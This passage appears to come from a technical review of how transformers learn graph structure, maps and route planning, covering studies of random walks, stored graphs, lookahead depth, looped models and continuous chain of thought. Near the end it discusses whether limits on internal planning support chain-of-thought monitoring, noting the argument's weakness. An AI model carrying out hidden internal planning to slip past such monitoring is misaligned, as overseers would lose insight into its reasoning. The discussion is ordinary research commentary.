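All three models did well on their own tasks, but they performed differently on larger grids. The random-walk model predicted the next step with 98.3 per cent accuracy on five-by-five grids. The shortest-path model was perfect on four-by-four grids, but on five-by-five grids it found only 3.6 per cent of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. Such a path requires four moves in the same direction, which is impossible on a four-by-four grid. The shortest-path model also scored zero when the walk describing the grid differed in length from those in training.

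The hybrid was in between. It found 78 per cent of the edge-to-edge paths and averaged 42.2 per cent over all paths on five-by-five grids and 17.4 per cent on six-by-six grids. It scored 28.6 per cent on paths longer than the six-step maximum in its training grids.

The random-walk model's high score needs careful interpretation, because predicting a legal next step is much easier than planning a route. On a five-by-five grid, a direction chosen at random is legal 80 per cent of the time, although the model also has to name the cell it leads to. The model also passed a harder test, completing the loop every time it was given a walk that had visited every cell and could return to its start in one move.

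### A map that replaces the directions

In the random-walk model, a linear probe for each cell's coordinates explained 15 per cent of their variance at layer 1 and 93 per cent at layer 8. The directions for the horizontal and vertical coordinates were almost perpendicular, as on a map. At layer 8, the model also stopped depending on the earlier direction words.

The match between the two results is much stronger evidence for a map than the probe alone, but erasing the direction words doesn't show that the model uses the particular coordinates the probe decodes.

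To find how the process starts, Baumgartner and colleagues also copied the first layer's attention output at a direction word into a different walk, at a word for another direction. In 97.4 per cent of trials, the model then predicted the cell in the copied direction. The first layer therefore seems to encode "one step north" in a form that works from any cell.

The model also uses a shortcut when it has little information. After two or three steps of a walk, it tends to return to the previous cell, which is always a legal move and whose name has already appeared in the walk. Its accuracy is 100 per cent at this point, drops to 71 per cent after about 11 steps as the tendency to turn back weakens, and recovers to above 96 per cent after 30 steps. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the dip marks the change from the shortcut to the map.

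The shortest-path model needed the direction words in every layer. It gave nearly identical representations to cells that mirrored each other across the grid's horizontal midline, perhaps because its training walks had the same symmetry.

The hybrid's representations looked more like a grid than the shortest-path model's, but both models depended on the direction words in the same way. The hybrid therefore did better on larger grids without changing its strategy. Better generalisation alone is not evidence that a model has switched from a shortcut to a general algorithm.

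Baumgartner and colleagues attribute these differences to whether the training data was exploratory or goal-directed, but the models also differed in other ways. The random-walk model learned from every step of a 120-step walk. The other two learned only from the path they had to output, which averaged about four cells, and their training did not directly reward them for understanding the walk. The hybrid also started from the weights of a model that already had a strategy, and the researchers trained it at a tenth of the original learning rate. It might have learned a map if it had started from random weights.

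### Too hard or too narrow

Neither explanation accounts for the other's results. The longest shortest path on a four-by-four grid has six steps, which a 12-layer model should be able to handle, so excessive difficulty doesn't explain why the shortest-path model failed to form a map. The problem seems to have been that a narrower method solved the examples just as well as a general algorithm. In the connectivity experiments, the problem was examples that the general algorithm could not solve. Limiting the graphs' diameter was enough to change what the model learned, even though the task and the source of the graphs stayed the same.

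Beckmann and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the effect of data, using models that learn Manhattan's streets from taxi rides. Two models had the same architecture and the same next-token objective, but one trained on random walks and the other on noisy shortest paths:

| | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections a probe could identify at least 90% of the time | 17.1% | 99.6% |
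| Street connections a probe could recover | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Rides completed despite forced detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |
| Error when steering by the internal goal direction | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The gap is enormous for knowledge of the street layout and small for knowledge of which way to head. From goal-directed data, the model learned the rough direction to its destination but very little about where the streets go, and it failed when a detour took it off its usual routes.

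Random walks are not always better, however. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter language model on two planning tasks, including one about stacking blocks. They compared three kinds of training data: optimal plans, plain random walks and random walks that never return to an earlier state. At a random point in each test plan, they checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. It did so about 9 per cent of the time after training on optimal plans, 81 per cent after plain random walks and 29 per cent after walks without repeats.

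The ranking changed on block problems larger than those in training. With six blocks, the model trained on plain random walks reached none of the goals, even though 72 per cent of its plans contained only valid actions. The model trained on walks without repeats reached 53 per cent of the goals, and the one trained on optimal plans reached 59 per cent. The plain walks had at most five steps and often reversed earlier moves, so they gave the model little practice at reaching states far from the start.

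The low score for optimal plans is also misleading. Probes could distinguish valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all the models, so the model trained on optimal plans also encoded which actions were valid. Its training just did not require it to rank a valid but useless action above an invalid one.

"Exploratory data" thus combines at least two properties that can occur separately. Plain random walks teach a model to give some probability to every legal move, which helps on tests of which moves are legal. Walks that avoid repeats cover more distant states, and in Emami and colleagues' experiment this coverage is what helped the model reach goals on larger problems.

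## What does a transformer learn about one fixed graph from example paths?

A transformer trained on routes through one fixed graph usually learns the graph's edges well. It is less reliable at inferring that one node leads to another when no single training route shows the connection. Some models never learn these connections and others learn them almost perfectly, and the difference seems to depend largely on the training examples. In this setting, the model stores the graph in its weights and is tested on new pairs of nodes from the same graph.

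### Two tables and a sum

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit account of what the weights store. Its models read sequences that list the start, the goal and then the whole path, so the path 1→2→3 is written as 1 3 1 2 3.

A model can answer such queries with two tables, the adjacency matrix A and the reachability matrix R, where R(t,k) is 1 if k can reach the goal t. From node i, the model can safely move to any node k where A(i,k) and R(t,k) are both 1. It needs no lookahead, because R already contains the result of the search. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can follow this rule, provided its embedding size grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

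To find out whether training produces the two tables, they analysed a simplified model that gives each possible next node k the score

M(i,k) + V(t,k).

M is in the MLP and depends on the current node, while V is in the attention layer and depends on the goal. The slope of the loss with respect to M(i,k) is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to k each time the current node is i, minus the number of times k came next. If k never follows i in the training paths, the slope is always positive and training keeps lowering M(i,k). Similarly, V(t,k) keeps falling if k is never the next node on a path to t.

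M therefore comes to record the edges that appear in the training paths. For each goal, V records only the nodes that appeared after the start node on some training path to that goal, which Wang and colleagues call observed reachability.

Ordinary one-layer transformers developed similar tables. These transformers put nearly all their attention on the goal, as the simplified model assumes. On a graph of 100 nodes, the large entries in the transformer's equivalent of M corresponded exactly to the graph's edges.

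### A connection that two paths imply

Suppose a graph has four nodes and the training paths are 1→2→3 and 2→4. Together, these paths show that 1 can reach 4 through 2. But the only training path to 4 starts at 2, so 2 is never the next node on a path to 4. Training therefore lowers V(4,2), just as it would if 2 could not reach 4.

If each recorded entry counts as one point, the scores for the first move from 1 to 4 are:

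| Next node | Recorded edge from 1 | Recorded on the way to 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from 1 to 2, which is correct, ties with jumping from 1 to 4, where there is no edge. Gradient descent on these two paths also gives nodes 2 and 4 exactly equal scores if all the weights start at zero, because what the model learns about leaving 1 mirrors what it learns about arriving at 4. The tie therefore doesn't come from counting in whole points. If the model chooses 2, the next move is easy, since 4 then scores two points and 3 scores one.

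Wang and colleagues found this weakness in full transformers too. In most cases accuracy was much lower for pairs like this one, where no example path led to the goal from the start or any of its direct successors. Models with six layers and six heads had the same problem. In the one-layer models, the weights for real but unobserved connections were almost the same as those for nodes that could not reach the goal.

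They attribute this failure to the training objective, arguing that a model which inferred extra connections would fit the observed paths less well. That is true of the simplified model, because it uses the same entry V(4,2) at every node. A full transformer could treat the combination of current node 1 and goal 4 separately. That combination never occurs in training, so giving the right answer for it would not increase the training loss, and the objective neither rewards the inference nor rules it out.

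### Legal turns in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a transformer could recover a real street map from taxi rides. Their graph of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a ride's origin, destination and compass directions. The rides follow shortest paths, noisy versions of those paths, or random walks.

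On new pairs, between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn was legal. But a high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence that a model has learned a map, as Vafa and colleagues showed with a version of Connect 4 in which play continues until the board is full. If the seven columns are each 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

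Their stricter test uses two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. Both routes have the same legal continuations, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50, where 1 is perfect. To draw a map that fit the random-walk model's routes, the researchers had to include streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

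They then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path model evidently depended on staying on familiar routes. The random-walk model is harder to judge. Beckmann and colleagues later re-examined it and found that its internal map was much better than its routes had suggested. In one test, they edited the model's internal representation of its position, changing it from one intersection to another that was one move from the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, the model chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

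They traced most of its illegal moves to errors in tracking the current intersection. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the model's activation space. The signal for the current intersection weakens when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away, which almost never happens in training. A different intersection can then become the most active, and the model makes a move that would be legal there. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of rides with no illegal moves from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

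Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the two-route test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model placed both routes at the correct intersection. It lost track of its position afterwards, during difficult continuations. The low score therefore reflects trouble keeping track of position, not a failure to place the two routes at the same intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal in their own run of the test, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still fits the models trained on shortest paths, in which Beckmann and colleagues found little of the street map.

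### Large stars in the weights

Transformers can learn the path-star task when one fixed star is stored in their weights, although ordinary next-token training fails when each prompt lists a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on fixed stars of up to 50,000 nodes. The training data contained every edge in both directions, each as a separate two-node example, and the full paths to 75 per cent of the leaves. The models then had to write the paths to the remaining leaves.

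They did so with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Some also succeeded when the only path-finding target was the first node, which is the one hard choice in the task. Guessing among the 10,000 chains would be right 0.01 per cent of the time. A record of which nodes had been reached from which in training could not have helped, because the held-out leaves never appeared as goals there.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by contrasting two ways to store a graph. In associative memory, the score for moving from u to v is

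Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where Φ(u) is the embedding of u. The embeddings are arbitrary labels and the matrix W holds the table of edges. Getting from a leaf to the first node of its chain then takes one lookup per edge. In geometric memory, the score is simply

Φ(u) · Φ(v),

and the embeddings themselves place nearby nodes close together, including nodes that never appeared in the same example.

A star with two chains, S-A-B-G and S-C-D-E, shows how this helps. The Fiedler vector of its Laplacian, D − A, gives the nodes these values:

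| G | B | A | S | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

If the goal is G, multiplying each node's value by G's gives 0.42 for A and −0.42 for C, so one comparison identifies the right chain. The values reflect the whole graph, even though no edge example contains both A and G. The coordinates in *Spectral Journey* are similar, but here training computes the values once and stores them.

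The embeddings of the large models fit this account. A leaf's embedding was closer to that of the first node in its own chain than to those of the first nodes in other chains, even after training on edges alone. When the researchers froze the embeddings, the models failed to learn the task. This is good evidence that the embeddings matter, though a more direct test would be to move a leaf's embedding to another chain and check whether the route changes too.

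It is less clear why training produces this geometry. On very small graphs, a wide model can store the edges as a table in two training steps, while learning the geometry takes about 100. For sparse graphs such as stars, the table is at most twice as complex as the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that even a two-layer network without attention drifts towards the graph's leading eigenvectors, although nothing in the set-up forces it to. They leave open why the same tendency prevails in transformers.

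They suspect that the *ALPINE* models failed to infer connections because they were trained only on paths, without separate examples of edges. Khona and colleagues' model, which trained on every edge of its 200-node graph, did generalise to new pairs. Direction may also matter. Models could learn the large stars only when the training data included reversed edges, whereas the edges in *ALPINE* run one way. The product Φ(u) · Φ(v) is the same in both directions, so the simplest form of geometric memory cannot record that node 1 reaches node 4 but not the reverse. The successes are also limited to stars and a similar tree-shaped graph.

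### Edges that do not exist

Models that have learned a graph well can still produce edges that aren't in it. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens, one early in training and one late.

A transformer can learn to reuse paths from a fixed graph before it learns to follow the prompt. In one experiment, researchers took a graph of ten nodes, listed some of its edges in each prompt and asked for a path that used only those edges. At first the model often used edges that were in the full graph but missing from the prompt. With about 800,000 training examples it later learned to use only the listed edges, but with about 4,000 it never did, however long it trained.

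Models that have learned a graph in their weights can start skipping nodes on a path late in training, an error called path compression. Dai and colleagues trained six-layer models on shortest paths through graphs of 1,000 nodes, divided into communities with more edges within them than between them. Accuracy on held-out paths rose to almost 100 per cent and then declined with further training. It fell from 97 to 85 per cent in one graph with 50 communities, but only to 98 per cent in one with ten dense communities. The most common mistake was to jump to a node three edges away. The models tended to skip nodes with few outgoing edges, especially those that connected two communities, and jump to well-connected ones.

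Dai and colleagues suggest that the models confuse nodes that often appear a few steps later with nodes that come next. If a popular node regularly appears three steps after the current one, its probability can overtake that of the true next node. The jump from 1 to 4 in the small example looks like the same error but has a different cause, because that model had never recorded that 2 leads to 4. The models here had been almost perfect before they got worse. Deeper models were no less prone to this decline, so a lack of depth does not seem to be the cause.

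### Recognising an illegal move

A model can use the same stored edges to detect its own mistakes if it is trained to. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends the *ALPINE* set-up with sequences that contain a valid start to a path, one illegal move and then an abort token. Only the abort token counts towards the loss on these sequences, so the model learns to flag the illegal move without learning to make it.

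Adding two scores is enough to choose a move, but not to check whether a move follows a real edge. Suppose 1→2 and 3→4 are edges, while 1→4 and 3→2 are not. If a model scores each move as f(previous node) + g(current node), the scores of the two real edges add up to f(1) + g(2) + f(3) + g(4), and so do the scores of the two false ones. No threshold can therefore separate the real edges from the false ones.

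The check therefore needs a step that combines the two nodes in some other way. In the construction by Feng and colleagues, an attention head retrieves the previous node's row of the adjacency matrix. The MLP has one unit for each node v, which computes

max(0, [i = v] + A(p,v) − 1),

where p is the previous node, i is the current one and [i = v] is 1 if they match. The unit for the current node gives 1 if the edge p→i exists. All the others give 0. A total of 1 suppresses the abort token, and a total of 0 lets it through.

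Trained one-layer models depend on the same parts. After an illegal move on a graph of 300 nodes, they gave the abort token an average probability of 0.987. This fell to 0.008 when the researchers blocked both heads' attention to the previous node, and to 0.001 when they replaced the previous node with one that made the move legal. Removing the MLP's output at that position eliminated the abort response. These interventions don't show whether the units inside the MLP match those in the construction one for one.

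Feng and colleagues then discarded an attempt and started again whenever the model produced the abort token. On the 300-node graphs, the share of the larger models' returned paths that contained an illegal move fell from 2.4 to 0.4 per cent.

They also trained models on four ten-by-ten mazes, with each maze stored in the weights and the moves written as forward, left, right or turn around. Abort training cut the share of single attempts that crossed a wall from 22.5 to 9.4 per cent, but part of that drop came from attempts that the model abandoned without finding a route. When the model restarted after each abort, some of the new attempts also crossed walls, so 13.7 per cent of the routes it returned contained a wall crossing. Another 20 to 23 per cent ended in the wrong place, an error the abort token had not been trained to catch.

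### A map or a table of seen connections?

The models in *ALPINE* store reachability as a table of connections seen in training. They also store the edges, and a complete list of edges is a map in the sense that every route can be worked out from it. But the models store 1→2 and 2→4 without having a step that joins them. The abort models support this reading, because a model that can check a move against its stored edges can still propose an illegal one.

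In the star graphs, the model joins connections together during training, before it is asked for a path, and stores the result in its embeddings. The embeddings therefore hold more than a table of the connections it saw, but what they record is closeness, which can be accurate even when the model has the connections wrong. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, found such a case in a language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained first on the distances and directions between 1,024 places in a simulated city and then on the shortest routes between them.

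Training included routes between 200 of the places and the other places, but none between two of the 200. The model still gave the exact shortest route for 83.63 per cent of these new pairs, and a probe could locate each place to within a few kilometres on a map 100 kilometres wide. But when the researchers switched the route to a different road at an important step, the model chose the next road correctly only 11.85 per cent of the time. It recovered better at places where the training routes often turned. Xia and colleagues concluded that its knowledge of the roads was probably fragmented and local.

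The evidence for a map is strongest in the model trained on random walks through Manhattan. It represents individual streets, and editing its internal representation of its position changes its moves to match. But the map is useful only to the extent that the model can keep track of where it is.

### Why a new graph is not a fair test

Testing these models on a wholly new graph cannot show whether they have a general method for finding routes, because even a model with a perfect search procedure would fail. The prompt lists no edges, so the model can use only the edges stored in its weights. Those edges are wrong if the new graph reuses the old node names, and if it has new names, their embeddings are untrained.

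More training could supply the new edges, but it could also change the procedure. Freezing the part of the model that does the computation and replacing only the stored content could avoid this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this for simple facts in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Their one-layer model memorised random pairings of subjects and attributes, and its frozen MLP could retrieve entirely new pairings once the subjects had suitable new embeddings. An equivalent experiment on routes would fit new node embeddings to the edges of a second graph, freeze every other weight and then prompt the model for paths.

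Even when the prompt lists edges, a model can still rely on a memorized graph if those edges always come from the same one. Dai and colleagues' model, trained on a ten-node graph, eventually learned to avoid edges that the prompt omitted, but it never had to follow an edge that the full graph lacked.

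## How many steps ahead can a model look before it answers?

A six-layer transformer could look from 5 to 729 steps ahead in one forward pass, depending on how its layers combine edges and what it has to output. Trained models usually look far fewer steps ahead than their layers allow. When every training graph needed the same lookahead, a small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and fine-tuned language models reached three to five.

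Depth limits reach because dependent lookups need successive layers. Researchers have found four different rates for a model with L layers:

| Method | Reach | With six layers | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction heads | L − 1 | 5 edges | Each node has one parent, and the first layer joins the edges |
| Path merging | 2^(L−1) | 32 edges | Every node copies the largest set available at every layer |
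| Matrix powers | 3^L | 729 steps | The input is an adjacency matrix of an undirected graph, and the model only reports which nodes are connected |
| Depth-first search with lookahead | 1 + 2^(L−3) | 9 steps | The input is a list of directed edges, the weights are set by hand, and the model must choose its next move |

These figures describe different tasks. A trained six-layer model climbed five edges, but no trained model has carried out the ideal doubling.

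### Why depth-first search takes two layers

The nine-step figure comes from *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, by Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi (November 2026). Their model writes out a depth-first search, moving to an unvisited child if there is one and back to the parent if not. Ma and Sojoudi wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Even finding a node's child is hard for a single layer. The prompt lists each edge as two tokens, and before the first layer, the position of the second token holds no information about the first. An attention head can find the current node in the list, but it can't identify which token is the other end of that edge, so it has to retrieve information about all the edges at once.

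The proof turns this into a problem about messages. Alice has M bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. If Alice doesn't know which one and can send only a single message, the message must contain about M bits. Ma and Sojoudi build a graph with M edges in which Alice's bits determine where the edges end, and Bob's choice determines which edge starts at the current node. A one-layer model that named the right child would give Bob the answer. But what Alice's tokens contribute to the last position doesn't depend on Bob's choice, so Alice could compute that contribution and send it as the message. It must therefore carry about M bits, so

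heads × width × precision ≥ c · M

for some constant c. A graph of N nodes can have on the order of N² edges, so the required size grows as N². For 100 nodes, the hard cases in the proof have 1,089 edges.

A two-layer model avoids the problem because its first layer joins the nodes of each edge, as in the tree model, and those of each move already written. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head adds c₁ to the score of every child of the current node and subtracts c₁ each time a node appears in the written search. Negative totals count as zero.
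- The backtracking head looks at the moves into and out of the current node. It adds c₂ to the node before each arrival and subtracts c₂ from the node after each departure.

For example, the model might have written A, B, D, B on the tree with edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and F→H. The scores for D cancel, E gets c₁, and A gets c₂ because the model first reached B from A. Since c₁ is larger than c₂, the model moves to E. After it returns to B, the scores for both children cancel and only A has a positive score, so the model moves back to A.

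The width has to grow with N because the model must keep track of which nodes it has visited, and each number needs about log N bits of precision, so the total size is of order N log N. The comparison is about how much information one layer must deliver to one position. The two-layer model doesn't necessarily have fewer parameters or run faster, since both models use N × N matrices and may have to read N² edges.

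### Spending more layers on lookahead

The two-layer model chooses among unvisited children without checking where they lead. With three or more layers, a model can first check whether the goal is within a certain distance of each child. With six layers, it works like this:

| Layer | What it does | Distance covered from each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | joins the two nodes of each edge and copies the goal | 0 |
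| 2 | collects each node's children | 1 |
| 3 | joins the sets of reachable nodes | 2 |
| 4 | joins them again | 4 |
| 5 | joins them again | 8 |
| 6 | checks for the goal and chooses a move | 8 |

The middle layers do a form of path merging, in which each edge's position combines the sets of nodes it has reached so far. Three of the six layers don't double the reach, which is why it is much lower than 32. The other three extend it to 2^(6−3) = 8 steps from a child of the current node, or 1 + 8 = 9 steps from the current node itself.

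The check gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't rank the children that pass. Suppose the start has edges to nodes 2 and 3, node 3 leads directly to the goal, and node 2 leads there through nodes 4 and 5. Both children pass, and the model picks node 2 because it has the lower number. It then follows a four-edge route even though a two-edge route was available. Ma and Sojoudi therefore don't claim that the longer horizon makes the search exponentially more efficient in the worst case.

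### What gradient descent finds

The learning proof covers only the two-layer model. The training graphs all have the same shape, a chain of three edges leading to a node with several children, and only the node names change. The goal is unreachable, so the written search visits every child in turn and then goes back up the chain. Training changes only the weights that determine where the second layer's two heads attend.

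After training time t, the strength of the forward head grows roughly as 2 log t and that of the backtracking head as log t. An unvisited child therefore comes to outscore the parent. The proof also bounds the loss on every directed graph with the same N node names, at every valid stage of a search. In the worst case this loss shrinks at least as fast as

t^(−(N−1)/N),

which for 16 nodes is almost as fast as 1/t. The loss counts a move to any unvisited child as correct, because several may be equally good.

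The model generalises well to graphs of different shapes, including graphs with cycles, but not to graphs with more nodes. In an experiment with 16 node names, Ma and Sojoudi tested it on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. It handled most of them correctly early in training. States where the current node had an edge back to its parent took about 500 times as long to learn, because both heads added to the parent's score.

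If the starting weights are all equal, the backtracking head never becomes active under a common convention for the slope of the activation function at zero. No theorem shows that training finds the doubling layers, so the 1 + 2^(k−3) horizon for k layers describes only what a transformer can express.

### The depths that models reach

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested what models learn when training includes no easier versions of the problem. They used path-star graphs with k branches, each m edges long, so a chain of five nodes has m = 4. The model had to output only the first node on the way to the goal.

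To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model counted as reaching depth m if it beat chance for at least one of five values of k between 2 and 10, at a strict significance level of 0.00001. Each trained model learned from graphs with a single k and m.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest m reached |
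|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | prompted without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | prompted with three solved examples | 7 |

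Too few layers did not cause the small transformer's failure at m = 4, since it had eight layers and versions with 16 and 32 also failed. In every case, the model either jumped suddenly from chance to near-perfect accuracy or memorised its training graphs. Frydenlund's ordinary training runs also failed at m = 4, with 100 million graphs, so the small transformer's limit is probably not just a lack of data.

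The limits for the larger models are less certain. At a depth of m = 5, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed at that depth only with four branches. It looks as though some runs happened to find the solution while others didn't, since a fixed limit on depth wouldn't produce this pattern. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit.

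Without examples, GPT-5.4's limit was five, but it narrowly missed six. At m = 6 its skill was above zero for every number of branches, between 0.10 and 0.23. With ten branches it got about 25 of 100 graphs right, and the test required 26. The model dates from March 2026 and newer ones have replaced it, so neither of its limits is current.

### Carrying a method further than training found it

Models could apply a method at greater depths than those at which they could learn it. GPT-4o and Qwen 3-32B learned nothing from training on graphs with m = 6, but Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned only at m = 5, did better than chance up to m = 8. In the detailed results, GPT-4o did better than chance up to m = 9, although the paper's abstract gives eight as the limit.

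Qwen 2.5-7B, trained at m = 3, did no better than chance on deeper graphs, but 95 per cent of its errors were nodes further along the correct branch. On the path S→A→B→C→G, for example, it might answer B when the right answer was A. These errors suggest that the model traced back from G and stopped too soon, because guessing among the neighbours of S would not produce them.

For the small transformer, Xu and colleagues computed a backtracking ratio, the share of the last position's attention to edges that falls on the correct path. Attention spread evenly over k branches gives a ratio of 1/k. At m = 4, where the model failed, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, almost exactly 1/k. At m = 3, the model solved the cases with 3, 4 and 5 branches, and the ratio was well above 1/k in each.

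The evidence that the model traces back from the goal comes from the attention maps for four and five branches, where early layers attend to the goal and later layers to edges nearer the start. The ratio doesn't indicate a direction. With two branches, it stayed at 0.50 even though the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model could check one branch and choose the other by elimination. They didn't change any activations, so the measure can't confirm either explanation.

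Gradual training let the small transformer look further ahead than it had learned to by itself. The researchers first trained it to write the path from the goal back to the first node, then removed the written nodes one at a time, starting with the goal, until it gave the first node immediately. With two branches, it was then perfect up to m = 6, but with three or more it still got no further than m = 3. Saparov and colleagues' models looked much further ahead after training on a mixture of depths, so the limit in the star-graph experiments comes at least partly from how the models were trained.

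Xu and colleagues argue that their results support chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If models can't plan far ahead internally, they have to write complex plans down. One weakness in this argument is that small models learned to search further when they trained on problems of mixed depth, and ordinary training data presumably contain easy and hard versions of many problems.

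### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers gain depth by reusing their layers. In the connectivity model of Yang and colleagues, each loop triples the distance covered, but because the values must also spread evenly, the guarantee of a correct answer requires more than

log₃( ln[s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)] / (−ln ρ) )

loops. Here s is the number of nodes in the largest connected part of the graph, and τ is the score above which the model calls two nodes connected. The value of ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for graphs through which information spreads slowly.

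For two separate chains of 16 nodes, ρ is about 0.9904. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives 5.46, so the model needs six loops. Three loops would carry information 27 steps, more than the 15 steps between the ends of a chain, but the values would still be too uneven for the model to detect every connection.

Too many loops create false connections if the learned weight γ is below 1. If training on four-node chains with three loops reaches the ideal γ, about 0.99998, the formulas guarantee the right answer for six to ten loops. If γ were 0.99 instead, false connections would appear by the fifth loop, before the model had found all the real ones, so even this small error could remove the benefit of extra loops.

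More loops during training bring the ideal γ closer to 1 but can also make that value harder to reach. After K loops, the graph-dependent part of the output has a weight of γ^((3^K − 1)/2). Starting from γ = 0.96, that is about 0.20 with four loops, 0.0000004 with six and 10⁻⁵⁸ with eight. With six or eight loops, the loss therefore hardly changes with γ. In experiments with matched compute, the six- and eight-loop models stayed near their initial loss, while the four-loop model reached the optimum. Starting from γ = 0.999 largely avoided the problem.

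A recurrent network can also build up a plan as it reuses its layers. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found that it extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and prunes them when they meet an obstacle.

### Keeping several nodes in one vector

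A model that writes its reasoning in words has to pick one node at each step. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back as the next input without converting it to a token, so the vector can represent several nodes at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can use this to search all branches in parallel. The task is to identify which of two candidate goals can be reached from a given start node.

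In the proof, the vector after c steps is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c edges of the start, scaled to length 1. On the example tree, starting from A, it contains:

| Step | Nodes in the vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, H |

The first layer joins each edge's two nodes. The second layer attends from the vector to all edges that start at a node the vector already contains, and adds the nodes at their ends. An MLP then removes noise and gives the nodes equal weight. Finally, the model compares the vector with the two candidates and picks the candidate that the vector contains.

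A transformer that reasons in continuous steps needs at most about D of them to search a graph with diameter D. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes ordinary tokens takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes, but nobody has proved that it needs that many. Each continuous step advances the search by only one edge, so the gain comes from following every branch at once.

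Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on graphs whose solutions took three or four steps, and it was almost always right. A two-layer model that wrote its steps in words was right about 75 per cent of the time, and a 12-layer one 83 per cent. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The models that wrote in words were trained on solutions that gave only the correct path, so they had to pick the right branch at once. A model trained to write out a search with wrong turns might have done better.

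The trained model's search was less even than the one in the proof. At the fourth step, edges at the boundary of the explored region received an average attention score of 0.61, but those on the correct path received 2.23. Edges the search had not reached received 0.12. The model therefore kept following several branches while favouring the correct one. This bias may come from training, which used the correct path to teach each step, although a second model trained to predict a random node at the right distance developed a similar preference. That model was also nearly perfect.

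A model shown one path per example surprisingly learns to follow several. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains this by μ, the strength with which the vector attends to edges that leave nodes it contains. If μ is close to zero, the model can't tell these edges from any others. If μ is very large, nodes with many such edges coming in dominate the rest, because each one adds to a node's score. A node with two of these edges scores 2μ and a node with one scores μ, so a softmax would give the first e^μ times the weight of the second, which is about 2.7 times when μ is 1 and 148 times when μ is 5.

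They proved that when a model is trained with continuous thoughts, μ first rises and then stays bounded. Earlier analyses of training without continuous thoughts found that comparable quantities keep growing. The rise lets the model follow real edges, and the bound keeps it from committing to one branch too early. The proof covers a simplified second layer and assumes that the first layer and all earlier steps already work.

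### Training the hidden steps on future tokens

Latent lookahead also feeds hidden vectors back into the model, but trains each one to predict a later part of the answer. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model produces a fixed number of these vectors and then writes only the next token. The vectors can attend to one another in both directions, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction for the next one.

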